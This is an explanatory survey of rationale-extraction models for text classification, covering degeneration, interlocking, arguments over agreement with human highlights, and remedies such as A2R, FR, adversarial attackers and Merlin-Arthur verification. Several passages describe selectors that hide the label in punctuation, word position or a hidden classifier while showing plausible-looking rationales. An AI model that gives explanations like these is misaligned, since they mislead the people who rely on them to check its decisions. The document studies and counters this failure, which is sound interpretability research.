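In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether sufficiency predicts how much a model can learn from highlights. They trained four small language models on six datasets, including e-SNLI, with and without an extra loss that directs attention to the highlighted words. The extra loss improved the average score on only six to eight of 14 task versions, depending on the model. The clearest benefit was for BERT, whose F1 at detecting arguments rose by 14% on new topics but only 1%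 on familiar ones. Sufficiency didn't reliably predict which tasks would benefit.

For individual texts, Kamp and colleagues subtracted the probability of the correct label given only the highlights from its probability given the full text. The model's predictions were generally correct more often for the texts with the largest differences than for those with the smallest. Kamp and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a small difference suggests that the highlights contain everything the model needs. The result is partly built into the measure, since a large positive difference requires a high probability for the correct label on the full text, which usually means that the model got the text right. They conclude that the measure reflects how the words around the highlights affect the prediction, and suggest calling it "contextual impact".

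In a comparison of two ways to combine several annotators' highlights of hateful posts, keeping every word that anyone had marked mostly worked better than keeping only the words that everyone had marked. Words that annotators disagree about can therefore be useful evidence, although a strict majority vote would count them as errors in a model's rationale.

### What agreement is for

Researchers disagree about whether an extractor should be judged by its agreement with human highlights at all. Much of the dispute is about what a rationale should explain.

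Liu and colleagues argue that a rationale should explain the connection between a text and its label in the data, rather than the output of one particular model. The RNP design can't guarantee that the selected words are related to the label. In their example, the selection is a single full stop. Comparing the selection with human highlights reveals this problem, whereas the full stop would pass a test of whether the predictor used it. Paranjape and colleagues add that people are likely to trust accurate models more if the models' rationales resemble human ones.

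The weakness of this argument is its assumption that a model with accurate predictions must have used the intended evidence. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, identifies this assumption behind all such comparisons. If a text contains several good reasons for a label, or an unintended clue to it, a model can be right for a reason that nobody marked. A low score then shows that the model differed from the annotators, but not whether its reason was bad.

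Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, reject agreement as a goal. They argue that a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, whereas a system built to give convincing explanations aims to persuade. This matters most when the model is wrong, because a convincing explanation then hides the error. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and holds that implausible explanations are the really useful ones.

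Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." If a selector has learned to imitate human highlights, and the training data associate "Iran" with negative reviews, it could classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. The rationale would look sensible to a person, and the predictor would have used it, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction.

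They also point out that people can understand a highlight either as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing what the decision needs, or as evidence for a decision already made. A select-then-predict model is supposed to produce summaries, but annotators who know the label highlight evidence for it. This is why a balanced summary of a mixed review loses points when it is scored against their highlights.

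An alternative is to predict from the full text first, then select words and check that the same model makes the same prediction from them. Because the selection can't have caused the original prediction, it serves openly as evidence for it. But this method can't guarantee that the unselected words had no effect on that prediction. Many selections can also pass the check, and choosing a meaningful one again requires some idea of what people find informative.

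Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that faithfulness isn't a complete standard either. A selector can pass information to a predictor through patterns that no reader would understand, and the resulting rationale would still count as faithful under the usual definition. Such rationales tend to look wrong to people, so low agreement with human highlights is a useful warning even if high agreement isn't the goal. Faithfulness and agreement need separate tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares three types of highlight explanations and finds that the type with the best results on most measures involved a trade-off between agreement with people and comprehensiveness.

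The argument about persuasion applies less to extractors trained on labels alone. The selector in the "Iran" example chose "disappointed" because it was trained to imitate people. An unsupervised selector has no such training, so if it picks the passages that people marked, it is probably because those passages help predict the label. High agreement is therefore more informative for unsupervised extractors than for supervised ones. This advantage shrinks when researchers use highlights to choose the settings, as Paranjape and colleagues did, because doing so favors models whose rationales look right to people, regardless of why the selector chose them.

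## Accurate predictions from signals that training itself creates

An RNP model selected only a full stop from a beer review that describes a "murky, semi-opaque honey" color and a low head, yet it correctly predicted a positive rating. Unlike the description, a full stop gives a reader no information about the beer's appearance, and negative reviews contain full stops too. Liu and colleagues explain that if a selector picks full stops from positive reviews and other text from negative ones, the predictor can treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review.

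Yu, Chang and colleagues named this failure degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). In their simplest example, the selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then label every text correctly from the word's position alone, so the rationale does not explain why a text is negative or positive.

### How punctuation comes to predict the label

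Suppose a dataset has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and every review contains a full stop and a comma. The selector picks one of the two marks from each review and passes only that mark to the predictor. It picks the full stop in 90 of the positive reviews and 10 of the negative ones, and the comma in the rest. If the predictor predicts "positive" for a full stop and "negative" for a comma, it is right on 180 of the 200 reviews, or 90%.

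All of this accuracy comes from the selector, which read the full reviews, could tell most positive ones from negative ones, and used punctuation to pass the result to the predictor.

In the original reviews, a full stop is independent of the label. If T is the full stop, Z is the selected text and g is the selector, then

P(positive | T is in the review) = P(positive) = 0.5

P(positive | Z = T, g) = 0.9

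The second probability depends on g because it applies only to full stops that this selector chose. Two variables can be independent in general but dependent once a third, here the selector, is fixed. The presence of a full stop gives 0 bits of information about the label, while its selection gives 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier research overlooked this difference. Rationale extractors should find text that is informative about the label, but they estimate how informative it is from samples their own selector chose.

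A code like this can grow from a small imbalance. Suppose an untrained selector picks the full stop in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones, and a comma in the rest. The predictor learns to give "positive" a probability of 0.55 for a full stop and 0.45 for a comma. On a positive review, the cross-entropy loss is then 0.60 with the full stop and 0.80 with the comma, so training makes the selector choose the full stop more often in positive reviews. Once the split reaches 90 to 10, the two losses are 0.11 and 2.30, so training reinforces the code much more strongly.

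The usual length penalties don't prevent this. With the RNP settings from the first section, selecting an isolated full stop adds 0.0015 to the loss, half as much as selecting the six-word phrase about the beer's color.

The position of the selected word can represent the label, so a code doesn't need punctuation. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies selectors and predictors trained jointly, with a penalty on the number of selected features. It proves that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution selects at most one feature. Beer reviews have two classes and about 145 words, which is more than enough positions for a code.

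Jethani and colleagues limited L2X, an extractor, to selecting a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor still identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits that well, but its position can if the selector has already recognized the digit and uses the position to encode it. Even perfect training could favor such a code over real evidence, so degeneration isn't only a result of flawed training.

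A selector can also leave out evidence it used if its choice of other features reveals that evidence to the predictor. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will survive. If a blood test for heart injury is abnormal, a heart scan may be the most useful evidence, and if the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be. A selector could use the blood test result to choose between the scan and the X-ray, then omit the test, because the predictor can infer the result from which image it receives. An annotator would mark the blood test too, so the selector would lose recall.

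### Training on random fragments

Liu and colleagues tested how accurately a predictor can classify its training data when the selected text contains little evidence. They trained a selector on only the length and continuity terms, so that it picked an effectively random 10% of each beer review, and then trained a predictor to classify aroma from these fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews.

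To check whether the fragments contained enough opinion to explain this, Liu and colleagues gave the same fragments to the full-text predictor. It was right only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictor trained on fragments also did much worse on validation reviews. They conclude that it had learned to treat meaningless patterns in the training fragments as signs of the label.

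The predictor had probably memorized accidental patterns in its roughly 30,000 training reviews, because a selector that never used the labels can't build a code that works on new reviews. This failure differs somewhat from the full-stop code, which can work on new reviews because the selector classifies each of them. The experiment still shows that a low training loss is poor evidence that the selected text is informative, and an unsupervised selector has little besides that loss to learn from.

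The 58% probably understates how much opinion the fragments contained, because the full-text predictor was never trained on fragments. In a similar test on beer appearance, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on random selections of the text. Accuracy was 65.7% with 10% of the text and 72.3% with 20%, compared with 87.6% for full reviews.

### Interlocking

A selector and a predictor can also get stuck on text that has some value but isn't the best available. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this interlocking. A predictor trained on poor selections predicts less accurately from better selections, because it has hardly seen any. So if the selector switches to better text, the loss rises, and training pushes the selector back to the worse text.

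The paper illustrates this with a text of two sentences, of which sentence A is the more informative. The table shows the loss for each combination:

| | Predictor adapted to A | Predictor adapted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks B | 20 | 2 |

The best combination of selector and predictor has a loss of 1. But if training starts with a selector that picks B and a predictor adapted to B, the loss is 2. Changing only the selector raises it to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20.

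Gradual changes don't solve the problem. Suppose the selector picks A with probability p, and we always use whichever of the two predictors has the lower average loss. The loss is then

loss(p) = min(20 − 19p, 2 + 8p)

The loss rises from 2 at p = 0 to 7.3 at p = 2/3 before falling to 1 at p = 1. The paper proves that the loss is concave in general, meaning its graph never curves upward. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in the selection probabilities, and the minimum of straight lines is concave. Its low points are at the ends, where the selector always makes the same choice, and gradient descent can settle at the wrong end.

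To produce interlocking on purpose, Yu and colleagues first trained RNP's predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, then trained the whole model as usual. The first sentence is usually about appearance, and it contains human-highlighted text in only 0.5% of the test reviews for aroma and 0.2% of those for palate. The table also includes two remedies described below. A2R comes from the same paper, and *FR* comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), who repeated the experiment.

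| Aspect | Epochs on first sentences | RNP accuracy | RNP selects first sentence | RNP F1 | A2R F1 | FR F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 82.6 | 14.5% | 61.5 | 69.2 | 72.8 |
| Aroma | 15 | 80.4 | 31.2% | 49.3 | 51.7 | 69.6 |
| Aroma | 20 | 76.8 | 80.5% | 11.0 | 46.3 | 70.6 |
| Palate | 10 | 77.3 | 63.9% | 5.5 | 45.5 | 57.7 |
| Palate | 15 | 77.1 | 83.1% | 1.3 | 27.7 | 54.5 |
| Palate | 20 | 75.6 | 100.0% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.9 |

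When training started normally, RNP's F1 was 65.9 on aroma and 51.0 on palate. After 20 initial epochs on first sentences, RNP selected the first sentence of every palate review. Its palate F1 was close to zero, but its label accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 75.6%.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review, choosing the mark to match the label in 70 to 80% of cases. At 80%, RNP selected the first sentence in 99.9% of the aroma reviews. Its F1 was 3.4, but its accuracy was 83.3%, almost the same as without the marks. RNP could have predicted better from the real evidence, but punctuation is easier to learn.

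Normal training showed milder signs of the same problem. On both aroma and palate, RNP selected sentences containing the reviewer's overall verdict for more than 20% of the reviews during the first seven epochs.

Liu, Wang and colleagues interfered with the selector instead. Before joint training, they taught it to select or omit a review's first token depending on the label, so the predictor could learn to infer the label from that choice. They stopped this pretraining at four levels of accuracy. At the highest level, whether the first token was selected indicated the correct label 75.5% of the time. RNP then reached 87.6% accuracy on palate, but its F1 was only 8.8, below the roughly 13 expected from selecting random words. Without the pretraining, RNP had an accuracy of 90.0% and an F1 of 65.5. FR still had an F1 of 51.0 after the same pretraining.

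### A second predictor for the unselected text

If the selector picks only a full stop, the praise and criticism stay in the unselected text. Yu and colleagues therefore train a second predictor on the unselected text and add a term to the selector's loss:

max(0, L(selected) − L(unselected) + margin)

Each L is the loss of a predictor on that part of the text. The term is zero only if the unselected text gives clearly worse predictions than the rationale. A selector that uses the full-stop code gets a large penalty, because the second predictor can still classify the review accurately.

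The paper's strongest test made a code easy to develop by giving the selector the label predicted by a full-text classifier. On beer appearance, with 10% of the text selected, this raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1% but lowered precision from 86.1% to 68.4%. Adding the second predictor raised precision to 85.7%, with accuracy at 86.2%.

The benefit was smaller for ordinary RNP. Precision rose by only 0.4 points at a 10% selection rate, while recall rose from 80.0% to 85.2% at a 20% rate. The extra term penalizes leaving evidence out, so it would be expected to improve recall.

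Yu and colleagues also removed the rationales from reviews that discussed only appearance and asked two people to guess the labels. They were right 63.5% of the time when RNP had selected the rationales and 58.0% of the time when a model that combined the second predictor and the label-aware selector had, so the combined model left less evidence behind. On similar reviews, RNP often selected color words, such as "yellow" in a negative review, and Yu and colleagues suspect that it had divided the colors into a positive and a negative group. But the color is a real clue if drinkers rate yellow beers lower.

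### A parallel predictor with soft attention

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* proposes a remedy called A2R, which adds a second predictor that receives the whole text with a soft attention weight on each part. The selector uses the same weights to pick parts for the ordinary predictor. It learns from the attention predictor's loss and from a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors, but not from the ordinary predictor's loss.

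Because the attention predictor can use every sentence, it can learn from good evidence even when the selector doesn't pick it. Yu and colleagues prove that its loss is convex under certain assumptions, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Attention alone wouldn't guarantee that unselected text has no effect on the prediction, so the finished model predicts only from the selected text.

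A2R recovered from most of the poor starts in the table, but it failed on palate after 20 epochs of pretraining. When Yu and colleagues then trained the selector through attention alone, which shouldn't interlock, it still selected the first sentence 97.3% of the time. They suspect that the pretrained predictor's gradients had become too small for it to learn anything new. On ERASER's movie reviews, A2R reached an F1 of 34.9, compared with 24.1 for an RNP model that also selected individual tokens.

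### A shared encoder

In RNP, the predictor's encoder receives only the selected text, so it can specialize in punctuation. FR uses one encoder for both selection and prediction, so that encoder also has to process full reviews.

In the *FR* paper, Liu and colleagues also found that RNP's predictor tends to learn faster than its selector, so it adapts to poor selections before the selector has improved. RNP did best when they set the predictor's learning rate to about a fifth of the selector's. A shared encoder keeps the two learning at closer speeds without this tuning. On one negative aroma review, both methods predicted the right label, but RNP selected only a hyphen, while FR selected a passage that begins "stale cereal grains dominate".

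They offer a proof that a perfectly trained FR gives the same output for all uninformative rationales, so a full stop and a comma couldn't stand for different labels. They start from the fact that adding an uninformative token shouldn't change the prediction. From this they infer that the selection of the other tokens stays the same, and from that, that the encoder's vectors for those tokens stay the same too. Neither inference holds in general, because different selections can lead to the same prediction, and different vectors can lead to the same selection probability. The experiments with deliberately bad starts are better evidence for FR than the proof.

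### Random words in the rationale

Storek and colleagues make codes unreliable by replacing some of the selected words with random ones during training. Words with low TF-IDF scores are the most likely to be replaced. TF-IDF is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in others, so punctuation and words like "the" score low. In the example with the full stop and the comma, replacing the selected mark 20% of the time would lower the predictor's training accuracy from 90% to about 82%, since it could only guess in the affected cases. Training would then favor real evidence if selecting it could give 87% accuracy.

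This change raised agreement on FEVER, as it did on movie reviews and MultiRC. Sentence-level F1 on FEVER rose from 36.7 to 39.5, but label accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.2%. The best amount of noise differed between datasets, and too much noise removed useful evidence. The method occasionally penalizes words that people mark. In one film review, the selector left "film" out of a phrase that annotators had highlighted in full.

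Noise is less effective against a code made of informative words, because those words are less likely to be replaced. A selector could still mark positive reviews with one group of rare words and negative reviews with another.

### An attacker that looks for codes

The correction that Liu and colleagues tested on beer reviews adds a second selector, called an attacker, which searches each review for text that makes the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative one. The predictor then learns to give both labels a probability of 0.5 for the attacker's selections, while still learning the correct label from the ordinary selections.

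One objection is that a negative review may contain real praise. The attacker could select it, and the predictor would then learn to ignore good evidence. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this could go. Let a be the share of positive reviews that contain a certain kind of praise, and b the share of negative reviews that contain it. If the selector and the attacker choose it whenever they can, the predictor's probability of "positive" for this praise settles at

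1 − b / (2a + 2b)

If praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, this is never below 0.75, so the predictor still gives the right label.

Every review contains a full stop, so a and b are both 1 and the same formula gives a probability of 0.75. The full stop therefore still works as a code, but it is now less useful than real evidence. Praise that appears in all positive reviews and a fifth of the negative ones would get a probability of 0.92. On a positive review, the loss would be 0.09 with the praise and 0.29 with the full stop, so training would favour selecting the praise.

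On beer reviews, the attacker could change ordinary RNP's predictions in a large majority of cases. After the correction, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, about what random answers would give. The high rate for RNP doesn't prove that every case involved a code, because the attacker may have found real criticism of another aspect of the beer.

### Hotel reviews

Hotel reviews allow a clearer comparison of accuracy and agreement than beer reviews do, because their test sets are balanced. Each of the three aspects has 200 annotated reviews, about half of them positive. The table shows label accuracy followed by token F1. The RNP, A2R and FR results come from the *FR* paper, and the others come from later work by Liu and colleagues. All the models selected between 8.5% and 11.6% of the text, close to the share that humans marked.

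| Model | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 97.5, 47.1 | 97.5, 33.5 | 96.0, 31.6 |
| A2R | 87.5, 43.1 | 96.5, 37.2 | 94.5, 33.3 |
| RNP with random words | 93.5, 49.2 | 95.5, 44.0 | 96.0, 37.2 |
| FR | 93.5, 57.1 | 94.5, 44.8 | 96.0, 38.7 |
| RNP with attacker | 97.5, 51.7 | 97.0, 47.1 | 96.5, 36.4 |
| FR with attacker | 94.0, 57.3 | 97.0, 47.7 | 95.5, 39.4 |

The clearest case is service, where adding the attacker to RNP lowered accuracy from 97.5% to 97.0%, a difference of one review out of 200, but raised F1 from 33.5 to 47.1. The selection rate hardly changed, and precision and recall both rose by more than 12 points. Choosing between the two models by accuracy would therefore mean picking the one that agrees much less with people. On location, too, RNP was four points more accurate than FR, but its F1 was ten points lower.

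All these scores are well above the 9 to 11 expected from highlighting random words and the 16 to 21 from highlighting everything. The remedies mostly help, but A2R scored below RNP on location. The attacker experiments used a single seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned the same way as on the beer reviews, had F1 scores of 46.8, 53.3 and 39.9 on the three aspects. With only two worked examples in its prompt, it scored 51.6, 48.3 and 41.1, far better than its chance-level results on beer reviews.

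RNP's low F1 on service doesn't prove that it used a code, since about two thirds of the words it selected were outside the human highlights and could have been punctuation or real opinions about something else. FR also selected opinions about something else in one positive review, where it predicted the cleanliness label correctly from words about breakfast and the friendly staff.

### Whether a remedy can guarantee real evidence

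*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model isn't interpretable just because it predicts from a selection of the text. The paper describes a selector that contains a complete classifier. The selector picks the first word of a text if this hidden classifier predicts "positive" and the first two words if it predicts "negative". A predictor can then reproduce the hidden classifier's answers by counting words.

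A second predictor that reads the unselected text doesn't solve this. The selector could pick all the real evidence, leaving none for the second predictor, and still include the first one or two words as a code. The first predictor could then use only the code. Agreement with human highlights would be high, even though the highlighted evidence played no part in the prediction.

Jethani and colleagues propose testing for codes directly with EVAL-X, which trains a separate predictor on random parts of each input and then applies it to the selector's choices. Random selections are unrelated to the label, so this predictor can't learn the code. Given only a full stop, it should be right about half the time. Jiang and colleagues tested YOFO by training a new classifier on the rationales, which is a weaker check because that classifier could also learn the code. A weakness of EVAL-X on text is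 that it includes each feature with a probability of one half, so it almost never trains on selections as short as a single word.

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, agree that accuracy can't guarantee informative selections, but they prove a guarantee based on two other measurements, completeness and soundness. Their model has a selector called Merlin, a predictor called Arthur and an opposing selector called Morgana, which picks parts of the same input that lead Arthur to the wrong label. Arthur receives no information about which selector made the choice, and it can answer "don't know". Completeness is how often Arthur is right on Merlin's selections, and soundness is how often it avoids the wrong label on Morgana's.

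Arthur can't achieve both high completeness and high soundness by relying on punctuation. If he treats a full stop as positive and a comma as negative, Morgana can always pick the misleading mark, so soundness is zero. Answering "don't know" to both marks avoids this but reduces completeness to zero.

Let ε be the share of inputs on which Merlin's selection fails or Morgana's succeeds, when Arthur and Morgana both play as well as possible. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that Merlin's selections fully determine the label on some subset containing at least 1 − ε of the data. The restriction to a subset matters because Merlin can succeed on most inputs using features that are uninformative over the full data. Suppose one class has six pictures of one fruit each and one picture of all six fish, while the other has six pictures of one fish each and one picture of all six fruits. Each fruit and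 each fish appears once in both classes, so none of them is informative on its own. Yet Merlin can use fruit for one class and fish for the other, and this fails on only two of the 14 pictures.

A more general bound accounts for such datasets and for imperfect players. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on this work, explains that the bound depends on how often Morgana finds a convincing feature in the wrong class compared with how often Merlin finds one in the right class. The proofs cover only two classes, the property of the data that makes fruit and fish a problem is hard to calculate, and Wäldchen and colleagues tested the method on two small datasets. Liu and colleagues' attacker works much like Morgana, but their argument that it can always find a code assumes it has unlimited power.

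These replies don't address a further objection from Zheng and colleagues. A selector could use its hidden classifier to choose the three most positive or most negative words in a text. As in Jacovi and Goldberg's "Iran" example, the rationale would look sensible without showing why the selector chose those words. Zheng and colleagues therefore want people to be able to understand the selector itself.

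To test whether people can, they replaced single words in film-review sentences with words of similar meaning, such as "story" with "narrative". Even when the predicted label stayed the same, the selection changed in 23% of cases for RNP and 34% for the model by Bastings and colleagues. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They were right on 45 of 80 pairs, where guessing would give 40. The study is small, and an unstable selection isn't necessarily a code. If several words support a label equally well, a slight change to the sentence can change which of them the model selects.

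## Accurate predictions from real text that annotators did not mark

A model can disagree with annotators even if its training didn't fail. A selector may pick only part of the marked passage because that part is enough to predict the label. It may also pick a real opinion about a different aspect. Praise for a beer's smell, for example, helps predict the appearance rating because the two ratings tend to be correlated. Liu and colleagues distinguish correlations like this one, which are already in the data, from those that a selector creates.

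### One phrase can be enough

Suppose a beer review contains three phrases about appearance, "gorgeous amber color", "lovely thick head" and "beautiful even lacing" (lacing is foam that clings to the glass), and annotators marked all nine words. Any one of the phrases shows that the reviewer liked the look, so three extractors could each select a different phrase and all correctly predict "positive". Their rationales would have no words in common, and each would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.33 and a token F1 of 0.50.

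The training loss gives a selector little reason to add a second phrase. Suppose each phrase adds 3 to the predictor's score for "positive", and a sigmoid function turns the total into a probability:

| Phrases selected | Probability of "positive" | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| One | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| Two | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Three | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The length penalty is 0.02 per word, or 0.06 per phrase. Selecting either phrase lowers the prediction loss by 0.64, but adding the other lowers it by only 0.05 more, which is less than the penalty. The best solution is therefore to select only one phrase, and it doesn't matter which.

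A target selection rate makes the selector pick more words, but the loss is nearly the same whether those extra words are remaining evidence or irrelevant text, so precision can be low as well as recall. *Breaking Free from MMI* tested this on aroma reviews by replacing some of the human-highlighted tokens with random ones from the rest of the same review and giving the result to the predictor of a trained RNP model. Predictions improved more slowly once over 60% of the tokens came from the highlights.

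Jiang and colleagues list results for beer appearance that also suggest accuracy depends little on finding all the evidence. When FR selected 18.4% of the text, its recall was 82.6% and its accuracy 87.2%. When it selected 12.7%, recall fell to 53.3%, but accuracy fell only to 83.9%. For the BERT version of RNP, recall fell from 82.3% to 61.4% between two similar settings, and accuracy from 86.4% to 84.9%. These accuracies come almost entirely from positive reviews.

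### The maximum mutual information criterion

Researchers call the principle behind this training objective the maximum mutual information criterion, or MMI. The mutual information between a label Y and a rationale Z is

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading anything, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the rationale. The lowest cross-entropy any predictor can reach from the rationale equals H(Y | Z). Since the selector can't change H(Y), minimizing the prediction loss amounts to maximizing the mutual information, within the limit on length.

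A predictor can be as accurate with part of the evidence as with all of it. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and each review has two phrases that each match its label 90% of the time, with independent errors. One phrase gives 0.53 bits of information about the label, and both together give 0.74, so the second adds only 0.21 bits. Accuracy stays at 90% with both phrases because the predictor can only guess when they conflict.

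MultiRC is an exception, because its evidence is informative mainly in combination.

### Using the length of a vector

*Breaking Free from MMI* proposes a different loss for the selector:

−log ‖Enc(Z)‖₂

Here Enc(Z) is the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the rationale, and ‖Enc(Z)‖₂ is its length, or norm. The predictor still learns from cross-entropy. The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained network produces longer vectors for features it has learned to use than for unfamiliar ones. In the test with partly replaced highlights, the norm grew faster as the share of genuine tokens rose, so the selector still gained from finding the last of the evidence.

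The table shows token F1 averaged over five seeds, with about 15% of the text selected:

| Dataset | RNP | Norm loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

On appearance, the norm loss raised precision from 75.0% to 81.9% and recall from 59.7% to 65.3% without changing the amount of text selected. The selector replaced some unmarked words with marked ones, as expected from the argument about partial evidence. The gain on aroma is less certain because RNP's standard deviation there was 10.4 points.

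A long vector shows only that the predictor has learned to use the text, which could be praise for the smell or even full stops. The norm may therefore help a selector complete a good rationale, but there is no obvious way it could correct one about the wrong topic.

### Causes and correlates

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a small model to show why MMI can't separate the evidence for a rating from text that is merely correlated with it. The label is the smell rating, and the review has three passages, which cover smell, palate and the overall verdict. The smell passage influences the rating, the rating influences the overall verdict, and the palate passage depends on the other two passages. With the probabilities they chose, each passage matches the rating 90% of the time. Each therefore gives 0.53 bits of information about the rating, so MMI scores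 all three equally, however much training data there is.

An extractor may select a passage that only correlates with the label, even when the right passage is more informative. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, give an example in which a beer's brand affects both its taste and its appearance. The appearance passage matches the appearance rating 90% of the time, and the taste passage matches it 75.6% of the time. Under MMI, the appearance passage is the better choice. But a selector that starts with irrelevant words can lower its loss by moving to either passage, and it may never switch from taste to appearance. In a real review of a wheat beer, their RNP model selected text about taste and correctly predicted a positive appearance rating.

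### Rewriting the selected text

Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, keep the criterion and change the training data. They first train an ordinary extractor. In a copy of each training review, they then replace the words it selected with generated text that fits the opposite label. They add these new reviews to the data with flipped labels and train a new extractor on the enlarged set.

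For example, suppose a review praises a beer's smell and taste, and the smell label is positive. If the extractor selected the smell passage, the new review criticizes the smell but still praises the taste, and its label is negative. The praise for the taste now appears once with each label, so it no longer helps predict the smell rating.

Two masked language models (models that fill in missing words) write the replacements, one model for each label. They learn to produce text that the original extractor assigns to the intended label and that a separate network can't distinguish from real reviews.

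Nobody corrects the first extractor's mistakes. If it selects the taste passage when the label is smell, the smell passage appears with both labels and becomes less informative. Let α be the share of reviews with this error. If the labels are balanced and each passage originally indicates the label with probability p, the probabilities in the enlarged data are

smell passage: 0.5α + (1 − α)p

taste passage: 0.5(1 − α) + αp

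With p at 0.75 and an error rate of 20%, the smell passage indicates the label with probability 0.70 and the taste passage with probability 0.55. In this case, the method helps as long as the error rate is below 50%. If the taste passage was much less informative to begin with, there is less to gain, and the method becomes harmful at a lower error rate.

Plyler and colleagues tested the method on the original beer reviews, on the less correlated sets that Lei and colleagues selected, and on hotel reviews. They call the beer collection RateBeer, but the numbers of annotated reviews match the BeerAdvocate test set exactly. Every model selected 10% of the text. As a control, they also generated replacements that fit the original label, which adds data without breaking any correlation. The table shows token F1 with standard deviations over six models for beer and nine for hotels:

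| Dataset | Ordinary training | New text, same label | New text, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, correlated | 39.4 ± 12.8 | 27.7 ± 3.8 | 48.0 ± 7.6 |
| Smell, correlated | 35.7 ± 13.1 | 32.7 ± 18.9 | 49.0 ± 5.6 |
| Palate, correlated | 31.3 ± 8.0 | 29.3 ± 13.1 | 37.3 ± 1.6 |
| Appearance, less correlated | 62.4 ± 5.4 | 58.4 ± 4.7 | 59.1 ± 6.6 |
| Smell, less correlated | 63.8 ± 8.7 | 67.1 ± 2.9 | 69.6 ± 2.4 |
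| Palate, less correlated | 42.0 ± 26.9 | 60.0 ± 3.4 | 61.6 ± 2.8 |
| Hotel location | 24.9 ± 13.2 | 30.1 ± 10.5 | 38.3 ± 10.4 |

The correlated and less correlated training sets are the same size, so the first column directly measures the harm done by correlated ratings. Ordinary training scored 23 points lower on appearance, 28 lower on smell and 11 lower on palate with the correlated reviews than with the less correlated ones.

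On the correlated reviews, text for the opposite label raised F1 on all three aspects, while text for the same label lowered it. This is good evidence that breaking the correlation matters. But on the less correlated palate reviews, the two methods scored almost the same, so most of the 20-point gain there must have another cause.

Plyler and colleagues attribute the large standard deviations to runs in which the selector had little or no skill. These runs occurred mainly with the baselines, and excluding them brings the averages closer together. Much of the gain may therefore come from fewer failed runs rather than from better rationales in successful ones. Having fewer failed runs is still valuable to someone who has no human highlights to help detect them.

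The hotel result is particularly uncertain because the gain of 13.4 points is about one standard deviation and the nine models come from only three repetitions of the full procedure. Label accuracy was almost the same, at 78.2% with ordinary training and 78.1% with the new reviews. An ordinary GRU-based RNP does much better in the 2024 experiments by Liu and colleagues, with an F1 of 51.4 ± 1.0 on hotel location. The method clearly improved Plyler and colleagues' own transformer model, but a simpler extractor can do at least as well.

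### Evidence that holds across brands

Chang and colleagues add a constraint to MMI in a method called INVRAT. It divides the training data into groups called environments, such as brands of beer, and looks for text whose relationship to the label is the same in every group. In their small model, suppose 50% of smell passages are positive for one brand and 60% for another. A positive smell passage indicates a positive rating with 90% probability for both brands. For a positive overall verdict, the probability rises from 90% for the first brand to 92.6% for the second, and for a positive palate passage it rises to 91.2%. These changes show that neither the verdict nor the palate passage causes the rating.

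INVRAT detects such changes by training two predictors on the rationale, only one of which also receives the brand. In one version, the selector's loss is

L₁ + λ max(0, L₁ − L₂)

where L₁ is the prediction loss without the brand and L₂ is the loss with it. If knowing the brand improves the prediction, the relationship between the rationale and the label differs between brands, and the selector gets a penalty. Chang and colleagues prove that, in their model, the smell passage gives the lowest loss in the worst possible new environment.

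The method can remove only correlations that vary between the chosen groups. If a pleasant smell were correlated with a good appearance equally for every brand, dividing the reviews by brand wouldn't help. Liu and colleagues object that choosing useful groups requires knowing in advance how the misleading text relates to the real evidence.

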